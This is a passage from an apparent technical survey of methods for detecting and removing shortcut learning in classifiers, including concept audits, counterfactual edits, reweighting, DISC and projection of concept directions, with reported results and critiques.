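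The second test used skin-cancer classifiers. The researchers inserted a dark circle, like the edge of a microscope lens, into a chosen share of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the dataset. As the share rose from 0 to 90%, ICON's score for the circle at the output rose from about 0 to 43% of the importance assigned to all the named artifacts and diagnoses. The circle was detectable in the early layers of every network they compared in detail, but it faded before the last few layers in the network trained without it.

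They then audited this clean network with data in which the circle's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network can't have learned to use an artifact it had never seen, so the right score is zero. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score grew with the correlation and reached 12%, so someone using the probe would have suspected the network of using a shortcut when the correlation existed only in the audit data. ICON's score also stayed below 1% in a similar test with a time stamp that correlated with the circle, while the score from one type of CAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

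#### Brain scans

The last two tests used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and had no known right answer. One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, with drinking adding almost nothing. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but gave weight to drinking and several health-related concepts as well.

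Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced accuracy to 53.3%, so most of the apparent success depended on sex. The remaining 3 points above chance might reflect a weak signal of drinking itself. ICON could easily miss it, because its rule assigns shared variance to the stronger variable.

The other network predicted people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its predictions to age and left about 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and household income, all of which correlate with age in this cohort. Two further checks supported ICON's results. Removing a concept's correlation with age from the test data changed the average error by at most 0.07 years for each of the six concepts the researchers could test this way. A more sensitive statistical test found small dependencies on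 the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, including scan date.

ICON detects only linear relationships, so it may underestimate a concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way. It also needs labels for every concept on the audit examples. A borrowed detector could supply them, but if its grass score also partly reflects cows, ICON will attribute variance to the wrong variables. ICON also can't identify a concept missing from the list, because a large share of unexplained variance may mean that the list lacks an important shortcut or only that the relationship isn't linear.

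### The change that would correct a mistake

ICON describes a whole dataset. Someone who has just seen a model call a cow a camel may want to know what went wrong in that picture. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for a small change in concept scores that would correct the mistake. They start with a concept bank and fit a vector for each concept, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They scale each vector so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the examples used to learn it. Then they find the weights w that minimize

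loss(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂,

where b(x) is the picture's activations, t the rest of the network, y the correct label and cᵢ the scaled vector for concept i. The loss pushes the prediction towards the correct label, and the penalties keep the change small and limited to few concepts.

Suppose a classifier computes z = outline + 3 × grass − 2 and answers "cow" when z is positive and "camel" otherwise. A cow on a beach has an outline score of 1 and a grass score of 0, so z is −1 and the classifier answers "camel". Raising the grass score to just over 1/3 changes the answer to "cow". The model would have recognized the cow if there had been more grass, which suggests that it relies on grass.

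The method also limits the weights so that it can't add a concept already in the picture, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than the examples contained. These limits matter when a class has two shortcuts. Abid and colleagues trained a model on dogs that always appeared with either water or a bed. When the model failed to recognize a dog beside water, a simpler version of the method without the limits still suggested adding water, while the full version gave more weight to the bed.

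The main test used 20 models trained to recognize five animals. In each training set, one animal always appeared with a particular object or setting, such as dogs with snow. The method was then applied to 50 mistakes per model on pictures of that animal without that object or setting. The correct concept was among its top three suggestions for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% on the same pictures for a control model trained without the planted correlation. The suggestions therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on what the picture lacked. Weaker correlations were harder to detect, but the method still found the concept in most of the 20 scenarios even when only about 20% of the animal's training pictures contained it.

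The bank doesn't always need to contain the exact concept. When the researchers removed "bed" from it, the top suggestions for the dog model were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". A person could guess the shortcut from this list. But without "snow", the suggestions were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", which are much less helpful.

The medical examples show that the concepts can come from other datasets. For a classifier of 114 skin conditions, Abid and colleagues learned "skin hair" from ten pairs of images in a different collection. The method also pointed to dark skin in 23 of 24 mistakes on dark-skinned patients with allergic contact dermatitis. The training set had 259 images of this condition on the lightest skin types and 24 on the darkest. Dark skin is therefore a plausible explanation, but the classifier was only 20% accurate overall, so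 it would have made many mistakes on these patients anyway. The method sometimes suggested irrelevant concepts, such as "water" or "ashcan" for a skin image.

These explanations come closer to testing reliance than a probe does, because they change the model's activations and recompute the prediction. However, the changed activations may be a combination that no real picture would produce. The result also depends on how well the detector isolates the concept. If the grass vector contains some "cow", adding it would correct the mistake even in a model that ignores grass.

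### Editing the picture itself

Changing the picture avoids that problem, and the test is easy when the artifact is simple. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) start with pictures that lack the artifact and that the model doesn't assign to the class associated with it. They add the artifact and measure the share of pictures that the model now assigns to that class. They treat a model as relying on the artifact if the share is above 85%, and as clean if it is below 10% for every artifact and class.

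Pasting in a hospital tag is easy, but removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray requires redrawing what was behind it. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, do this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step:

1. Train the diffusion model on X-rays, and a separate classifier to recognize pacemakers.
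2. Add some noise to an X-ray, then remove it gradually. At each step, use the classifier to push the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. After the early steps, allow changes only where the edited image already differs clearly from the original. This protects the rest of the anatomy.
4. Run the diagnostic model on both versions and compare its predictions.

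The same procedure can add a pacemaker. To test the procedure, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic models on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples had the suspected shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut and the label were unrelated. The table shows the average absolute change in the predicted probability when they flipped the shortcut.

| Task | Suspected shortcut | Trained with 100% | Trained with 75% | Trained with 50% |
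|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age from a face | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the training correlation in every row, as it should, but it isn't zero for models trained on balanced data. Their change of 0.12 for pacemakers could be mistaken for reliance on the shortcut, so the test needs a comparison with a model that has no reason to use it. The direction of the changes also helps identify reliance. For the most biased model, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced model, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so its individual changes mostly cancelled out and were probably side effects of the editing.

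Editing only the pacemaker in an X-ray shows whether a model relies on it, and doesn't require diagnoses for the test images. Comparing accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers would be simpler, but it can't establish the cause. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, a model that relies on the text would do as badly on unusual combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis as one that relies on the pacemaker.

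The main risk is that the image generator can learn the same correlations as the model under test. If enlarged hearts and pacemakers often appear together in its training data, removing the pacemaker might also shrink the heart, and even a diagnostic model that doesn't rely on pacemakers would then change its answer. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease and by restricting the edited area. Some edits still changed too much, including edits to faces that altered more than the smile, so a person should check a sample of the edited images before relying on the results.

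### Shortcuts nobody has named

All these tests require an engineer to suspect a particular shortcut first. An engineer who doesn't suspect that a knee X-ray model relies on a hospital tag won't know which concept to add to the bank or which object to erase.

#### What explanations show to people

Many researchers have hoped that explanations of individual predictions would reveal such shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps of the most influential pixels, TCAV, and lists of the training examples that most affected a prediction. They trained models to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and compared the explanations for these models with those for models trained without these shortcuts.

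Heatmaps and TCAV could confirm that a model relied on an artifact when the researchers knew the artifact and it was visible, but both methods worked less well for blur. The more realistic comparison used ordinary pictures without the artifact, since someone unaware of a shortcut may not think to look at pictures that contain it. In that comparison, none of the methods reliably distinguished the biased models from the clean ones. Heatmaps also produced false alarms by highlighting artifacts that a clean model didn't use.

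They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped the uninformed group detect the problem. In the informed group, only TCAV showed evidence of a benefit, and only for visible artifacts. TCAV requires a user to name the concept first, so it can't solve the original problem.

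Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain the information needed to tell whether a network relies on a shortcut, even if people can't see it. For each of three artifacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using pictures of simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested whether it could identify which kind the remaining networks were. When the artifact was a small square, the classifier was right 80% of the time from heatmaps, 89% from influential training examples and 72% from extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on pictures without the square.

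This is good evidence that the explanations differ, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The shortcut was unknown only in that nobody had described it. The classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same artifact, which an engineer with one suspicious model doesn't have. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't perceive the information and that new techniques are needed to extract it.

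#### Following the weights

BEE, from Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, is one such technique. It examines how training changes a classifier's weights. It relies on the shared embedding space of a model such as CLIP:

1. Add a linear classifier to the frozen CLIP model. Set the initial weights for each class to the text embedding of its name, such as "fire truck".
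2. Train the classifier. The weights move away from the class name and towards whatever helps to predict the label.
3. Caption the training pictures automatically and extract frequent words and phrases. Use a language model and a dictionary database to remove those that belong to the definition of a class.
4. Compare the remaining phrases with the trained weights, and keep the highest-scoring ones for each class.

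The score of phrase c for class k is

wₖ · m(c) − minⱼ wⱼ · m(c),

where m(c) is the phrase's embedding, wₖ is the weights for class k, and the second term is the lowest similarity with any class. A phrase that is similar to every class therefore scores low.

For ImageNet, BEE linked firefighters to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this with an image generator. Their CLIP classifier correctly labeled all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. Of 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firefighters, it labeled only 5.3% correctly and 93.4% as "fire truck", although the researchers had checked that no fire truck was present. Shrimp had a similar but weaker effect on pictures of Bernese mountain dogs, where accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6% and the classifier labeled 37.2% as "American lobster".

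Accuracy on peafowl also fell for other ImageNet networks when firefighters were present, to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and 81.5% for a Swin transformer. This suggests that the shortcut comes from ImageNet, but a second object can also lower accuracy by distracting a classifier, without acting as a shortcut for another class. The share of "fire truck" answers was decisive for CLIP and would be better evidence for the other networks too.

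BEE's main advantage is that it doesn't need training examples that break the shortcut. To test this, the researchers removed every waterbird on land and landbird on water from the training data, then trained classifiers with a penalty for treating the phrases BEE had found as evidence for one class over another. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ERM and 46.6% with a penalty on random phrases. The improvement over random phrases shows that the phrases BEE found were relevant. On CelebA, however, the difference was only about one point (10.4% against 9.4%).

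The method can find only what the captions mention. Captions rarely mention the lens or how many times an image was compressed, so the method would probably miss the camera traces discussed earlier. It also depends on the filter correctly identifying which phrases belong to a class. BEE shows which shortcuts the dataset encourages, but models other than the linear classifier still have to be tested to see whether they learned them.

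#### Following the mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues) finds candidate concepts without a list of words. It uses a trained image classifier and a set of pictures with only class labels. It cuts the pictures that the model assigns to a class into patches and collects the patches' activations. *Non-negative matrix factorization* then approximates these activations as sums of a few patterns that contain no negative numbers. Each pattern is a candidate concept, which a person can interpret by looking at the patches where it is strongest.

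The next step uses the model's mistakes. For each misclassified picture with activations a, they calculate

a′ = a − d × (gradient of the loss with respect to a),

where d is the step size. This changes the activations in the direction that corrects the prediction. They then check which concepts the change has switched on or off. Suppose the model calls a waterbird in a forest a landbird. The correction should switch off a "forest" concept. If the model misses a landbird at sea, the correction should switch "forest" on. A concept's score for "landbird" is the average of two rates: how often corrections add it to missed landbirds, and how often they remove it from birds that the model wrongly called landbirds (each minus the opposite change).

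A landbird that the model misses probably lacks the shortcut, since it already has the shape of a landbird. But a bird half hidden by leaves may lack the core feature too.

The method worked well on Waterbirds. Concepts with a score above 0.55 mostly showed backgrounds, and suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, the high-scoring concepts had an average correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for other concepts. Many seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Suppressing the high-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, so they may be part of the shortcut that the label "gender" describes imprecisely. But the comparison with random concepts is weak, because suppressing those gave 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points.

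Patches work better for a local feature such as bamboo than for gender, which affects the whole face. Vitry and colleagues' method also requires enough mistakes to analyse. If every cat in the audit set appears with a bed, the model may not make any.

#### The same problem in sound

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) silence different parts of a recording to find which moments most affect the classifier's decision, and keep only the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model searches these descriptions for sounds that recur within a class. They keep a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

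The researchers trained five classifiers on data in which each classifier's target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound, so they had learned the shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and female speech for liquids (labelled "speaking"). For the fourth, wind for birds, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening.

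In the fifth pair, a ticking clock accompanied every dog in the training data, but removing the clock made no significant difference to the classifier, and no clock appeared in the lists of reported concepts. An audit of the dataset alone would have flagged the clock as a shortcut. One control is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, particularly since the lists also contained errors, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog.

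## Editing concepts and rebalancing data

Once an audit shows that a model relies on grass, the simplest fix is to remove grass from the concepts it can use. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model allows this because its final classifier has a visible weight for each pair of concept and class. Other methods change the training examples so that grass no longer predicts the label.

### Deleting a concept's weight

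Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two edits. *Pruning* sets a concept's weight for one class to zero. This also lowers the class's scores relative to the other classes, so the second edit rescales the remaining positive weights to make up for the loss:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + sum of deleted weights / sum of remaining weights).

In the earlier sheep example, fleece had a weight of 1.2 and grass a weight of 0.4. Deleting grass and rescaling gives fleece a weight of 1.2 × (1 + 0.4 / 1.2) = 1.6. Neither edit requires any data or retraining.

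The first experiment used MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by what appears alongside the main object. In each of ten scenarios, one of five classes always appeared with the same other object in the training pictures. For example, every table appeared with a dog in training, while the test pictures showed tables with cats. The researchers knew the shortcut and deleted the concept "dog" from the class "table". The results table gives average accuracy over the ten scenarios.

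| Edit | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Delete the concept | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Delete and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune on pictures like the test pictures | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Rescaling accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in the concepts-only model. These accuracies seem to cover only the class with the shortcut, so part of the gain may come from the model predicting "table" more often. The results also varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, as high as with fine-tuning, for cars that had always appeared with cats, but stayed at 76% for beds that had always appeared with dogs.

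In practice, users must decide for themselves which concepts to delete, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to edit models in nine similar scenarios. Each volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without seeing the model's accuracy. They deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average, in about 34 seconds.

When volunteers chose which concepts to delete, average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain depended on which concepts the volunteers chose. An algorithm that used test data to choose deletions reached 74.0%, and fine-tuning reached 82.4%. Every volunteer improved the average over the nine scenarios, but only eight improved all nine.

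The volunteers' edits don't seem to have lowered accuracy on the other classes. In a scenario where cars had always appeared with snow, editing the model with a residual raised accuracy on cars from 64.0% to 80.7%, and overall accuracy from 78.4% to 81.6%. The overall gain is about a fifth of the gain on cars, as expected if accuracy on the other four classes didn't change.

#### How a deleted concept returns

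The remaining concepts may still contain the deleted one. In the sheep example, the fleece vector was (1, 1) and the grass vector (0, 2). Adding one unit of grass to a picture's activations raises both concept scores by 1, which originally raised the "sheep" score by 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. After deletion and rescaling, adding grass still raises the fleece score by 1, and fleece now has a weight of 1.6, so the "sheep" score rises by the same amount even though the model no longer lists grass as a concept. A large bank makes this problem worse, since even random vectors can preserve most of what a backbone encodes.

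The shortcut can also return through the residual, which uses the whole embedding and doesn't change when a named concept is deleted. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give this explanation for the smaller gains with a residual in the first experiment. But the residual made little difference in the user study, where accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points with it and 9.9 without it. That study took its concepts from words instead of labelled pictures, which may have left less for the residual to explain.

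### Retraining after the deletion

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, also object that a model that relied heavily on the shortcut may not have learned to use other useful concepts, leaving it little to base its predictions on after the deletion. Ordinary retraining doesn't reliably fix this, because the shortcut still predicts the label in the biased data. When Enouen and Galhotra deleted background concepts from a Waterbirds model and retrained it, "water" and "bamboo" replaced "beach", "lake" and "forest" among its most important concepts.

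Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

1. A person marks the undesired concepts, and the model drops them.
2. The model's own concept detectors score every training image for the marked concepts.
3. A separate classifier learns to distinguish the real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives an image a probability η of being from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η).
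4. Images with low weights are likely to follow the shortcut. The method mixes many of them with pictures of the marked concepts, without changing their labels.
5. The model retrains on the altered images, using the weights.

Shuffling breaks the link between background and label, so the weights are higher for combinations that would be more common without it. If the scores recorded the background in Waterbirds perfectly, the ideal weight for each group would be the number of images expected without the link divided by the actual number. The table compares these calculated weights with the average weights that CBDebug produced from one user's choices.

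| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights weaken the link between bird type and background but don't remove it. After weighting, about 39% of waterbirds and 88% of landbirds are on land, compared with 5% and 95% before. Ideal weights would make both shares 74%. Imperfect background scores probably explain part of the remaining link.

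Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six computer science students, who marked concepts in the post-hoc model and in PIP-Net, which learns recurring image patches as its concepts. Only the final classifier of the post-hoc model was retrained, while all of PIP-Net was retrained. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In this version of MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

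| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug without mixing | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug beat the original model in every column, by up to 26.1 points. Deletion alone substantially harmed the post-hoc models, which used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. Deletion helped in the earlier user study, so its effect depends heavily on what remains in the model.

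The gains for post-hoc models on Waterbirds are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. The students also agreed on only about half of the concepts to delete from the post-hoc models, compared with 98% for PIP-Net on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift.

The language model GPT-3.5 could replace the students when the concepts had names. Its choices raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. The retrained model's top concepts for dark hair included "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house". Those three don't seem to be features of hair, so some shortcuts may have remained under other names.

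A cruder option is to discard the images that contain the shortcut. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe what distinguishes one unlabelled picture from others. On skin-lesion images, its descriptions revealed coloured calibration patches, which appeared with benign lesions. Removing the flagged training images and retraining a linear classifier cut the rate of patch-induced errors on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. The descriptions identified 83% of the images with patches, so some remained in the training data, but the high remaining error rate suggests discarding images is only a partial remedy.

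### Discovering unstable concepts with DISC

CBDebug needs someone to mark the shortcut. *Discover and Cure* (DISC), by Wu and colleagues, tries to find the shortcut automatically, then weakens its link with the label during training.

The concept bank contains 224 concepts in six categories, such as textures, nature and household objects. Stable Diffusion generated 200 pictures of each concept, using its name as the prompt. Generated pictures can be cleaner than photographs, such as those of trees in the Broden dataset, which often include people. A user still chooses which categories suit the task. For a skin-lesion model, colours and textures are included but furniture is not.

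#### Measuring a concept's sensitivity

DISC looks for concepts whose usefulness varies from one part of the data to another:

1. Train a network with ERM and use its activations and predictions to divide each class into two or three clusters.
2. Combine one cluster from each class to form an environment. Reshuffle the combinations during training.
3. In each environment, calculate how a training step would change the last layer's weights for each class. The dot product of this change with a concept's vector is the concept's *pull* towards that class.
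4. Assign each concept to the class with the strongest total pull. The *sensitivity* is the variance of this pull across environments.

(The paper's main formula uses the gradient of the loss, which points away from the update. Its explanation and proof use the update direction, as here.)

Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The first is 1 for a cat's shape and −1 for a dog's, and the second is 1 if there is a bed and 0 if there isn't. The last layer starts with zero weights, so it gives every picture a 50% probability of "cat". Each cat picture then adds 0.5 times its two numbers to the "cat" weights, and each dog picture subtracts 0.5 times its numbers.

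Two environments, one indoors and one outdoors, each contain ten cats and ten dogs. Indoors, eight cats and two dogs are on beds, so the average pull of "bed" towards "cat" is (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.15. Outdoors, the average pull is zero because there are no beds.

| Concept | Pull indoors | Pull outdoors | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bed | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0056 |

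DISC flags the bed because the shape's pull, though stronger, is constant. The result would change if bushes hid half the animals outdoors. If the hidden animals had a shape value of 0, the shape's outdoor pull would fall to 0.25 and its sensitivity would rise to 0.0156, almost three times the bed's. A core feature that is harder to see in some places can therefore look more spurious than the shortcut. Wu and colleagues prove that DISC improves on ERM in a simplified model, but their assumption that no single core concept contributes much rules out this case.

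#### Mixing concepts into the other classes

To break the link between beds and cats, DISC adds beds to pictures of dogs. It blends a training picture x with a concept picture c,

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)c,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label remains "dog". DISC picks concept pictures in proportion to their sensitivity, so a concept with twice the sensitivity appears twice as often. It recalculates the sensitivities in every pass through the training data, because suppressing one shortcut can make the network rely more on another.

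The table compares DISC with ERM and the best of 11 other methods. In this version of MetaShift, the training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes. The test images show both animals with shelves.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Best other method | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Worst-group accuracy | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
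| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUROC | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.551 |

The gain of 7.5 points on MetaShift is the most convincing. The gain on ISIC is larger (0.096, or 9.6 points), but the final model is only slightly better than guessing. ERM scores below 0.5 there because the ISIC test sets reverse the training correlations. On Waterbirds, DISC also gave extra weight to the rare groups, so that result doesn't test whether DISC works without group labels.

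Choosing the right concepts accounts for only part of the gain. With randomly chosen concept pictures, the method still had a higher AUROC on ISIC (0.493) than any rival method. But on MetaShift, it reached 64.5% with random concepts, compared with 72.6% for the full method in the same test.

When Wu and colleagues reweighted the examples instead of mixing pictures, they got 62.5% on MetaShift and 0.359 on ISIC, about the same as ERM. In CBDebug, by contrast, reweighting accounted for most of the gain in the post-hoc models, probably because those models retrained only a linear classifier. A large network can fit all its training examples whatever their weights, as in the early group DRO experiments. The weights therefore eventually make little difference, whereas mixing pictures changes what the network has to fit.

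#### When the bank lacks the shortcut

DISC can sometimes use a related concept when the shortcut itself is missing from the bank. When Wu and colleagues removed "bed" and "sofa", the top concepts for cats on MetaShift changed from "wrinkled", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Removing "bamboo" and "forest" lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.9 points. On ISIC, the bank had no ruler concept, but "stripes", which look similar to a ruler's markings, ranked second. These substitutes were visually close to the missing concepts, so a shortcut with no close relative in the bank would be a harder test.

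### Checking a repair with extracted rules

A higher worst-group score doesn't show which features the repaired model uses. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* proposes to check this by extracting readable rules from the network before and after the repair.

The method first fits concept detectors to the network's activations, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. It then builds a *mixture of interpretable experts*, small models that each imitate the network on some of the images and explain each prediction with a logical rule, such as "this bill shape and not that wing colour". A *selector* uses an image's concept scores to decide whether the current expert handles it. The remaining images go to a residual network, and the method extracts another expert from that network. It repeats this until the experts cover at least 90% of the images.

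Imitation is useful for an audit because an expert that copies the network's answers should also copy its shortcuts. *AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on a different way of extracting concept models, likewise says that a concept model will reproduce its teacher's shortcut if it matches the teacher. Such a model can expose the shortcut, but replacing the original network with it wouldn't fix the problem.

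On Waterbirds, the original network recognized 96% of waterbirds on water and 67% on land. The rule extracted for one waterbird that it had mistaken for a landbird included "forest". The researchers then fine-tuned the network with *metadata normalization*, which uses regression to reduce the effect of chosen variables on the activations. They chose the background concepts found in the rules as the variables. After fine-tuning, they fitted new concept detectors, extracted new experts and found no background concepts in the new rules.

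The repaired network had a worst-group accuracy of 94.4%, higher than the 90.6% the paper lists for group DRO. But the paper also reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% and an average accuracy of 90.2% for the experts plus the residual. The worst group can't be more accurate than the average over the same images, so these last two figures must come from different data or contain an error. This inconsistency weakens the comparison with other methods.

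The verification step also gives only limited evidence that the network stopped using the background. The experts may use only concepts whose detectors are at least 70% accurate. After the repair, all the background detectors fell below this threshold, so the new rules could not have included the background even if the network still used it. A detector with 65% accuracy can still carry useful information about the background. The absence of background rules therefore shows mainly that the backgrounds had become harder to detect. Editing the backgrounds of test pictures would better test whether the network relies on them.

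### What each method needs

The choice between these methods depends mostly on what is available. Someone who can't name the shortcut and has no concept bank might still have examples that break the shortcut. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses only such examples. It groups the images in each class by their CLIP embeddings, trains an image generator on the clusters, and generates more images like those in the rare clusters. It then trains a network on the real and generated images, and retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated ones. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift.

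| Method | What identifies the shortcut | Concept bank | Training examples that break the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | A person reading the concept list | Must contain the shortcut | Not needed |
| CBDebug | A person or language model reading the concept list | Must contain the shortcut, unless the model learns its own concepts | Needed for reweighting, less so for mixing |
| DISC | Variation between clusters | Must contain the shortcut or something similar | Needed |
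| Mixture of interpretable experts | A person reading the rules | Must contain the shortcut | Needed to separate the shortcut from the label |
| SAGE | Clusters of similar images | Not needed | Needed |

Deleting weights is the only one of these methods that clearly worked when every training example of a class contained the shortcut, because it relies on a person's knowledge instead of exceptions in the data. But deletion can't teach the model what a table looks like without a dog.

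When exceptions exist, the model can learn more from them, but the automatic methods may misidentify them. A small cluster in SAGE can reflect an unusual pose or poor lighting instead of a broken shortcut. Generating more such pictures does little harm, because SAGE keeps all the original data. A mistake in DISC could do more damage, because the concept bank it used for MetaShift includes "cat" itself. If DISC flagged that concept as unstable, it would blend cats into pictures that it still labels "dog".

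## Removing a shortcut inside the network

Rebalancing requires access to the training data and usually some retraining. Other methods leave the data unchanged and act on the network's activations, gradients or weights. Most of them start from a concept vector for the shortcut, so their results depend heavily on how well that vector separates the shortcut from everything else the network encodes.

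### Projecting a direction out

The simplest method gives every picture the same value along the shortcut's vector. Let v be the concept vector, scaled to length 1, a the activations for a picture, and m the average activations for pictures without the shortcut. The method replaces a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − m)).

The later layers then receive no information along v. This needs no retraining, but *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues) points out that the method assumes all other concepts lie at right angles to v.

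Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, describe each picture. A cow's shape sets a₁ to 1 and a camel's shape sets it to −1. Grass adds 0.6 to a₁ and 0.8 to a₂, so v = (0.6, 0.8) lies partly along a₁, which also encodes shape. The last layer computes z = a₁ + 2a₂, and the network classifies the picture as a cow when z is positive. With equal numbers of cows and camels, m is (0, 0).

| Picture | Activations | z | Activations after projection | z after projection |
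|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, no grass | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | −0.32 |
| Camel, no grass | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0.32 |
| Cow on grass | (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | (0.64, −0.48) | −0.32 |
| Camel on grass | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0.32 |

The original network gets only the camel on grass wrong. Projection makes grass irrelevant, since each animal now has the same score with and without it. But it also removes part of the shape information, and the last layer, which was trained on the old activations, now gets all four pictures wrong.

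Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that uses hurdles to recognize horses. The network's direction for hurdles is related to its direction for stripes, so suppressing hurdles could make it harder to tell zebras from horses. This example is only an illustration, but they measured such damage in one dataset of computer-drawn birds, where ten background objects appeared only with one of ten species. Projecting out the directions for all ten objects cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures without the objects from 93.3% to 3.6%.

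In another dataset, with two species, they added a green box to a third of the first species' training pictures and labelled those pictures as the second species. Projecting out the box's vector cut accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%. The vector overlapped with features of the second species, so removing it pushed clean pictures of that species towards the first species.

### Penalizing sensitivity to the direction

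Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune the network to ignore the direction instead of deleting it. If f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, they add this penalty to the usual loss:

(∇f(a) · v)².

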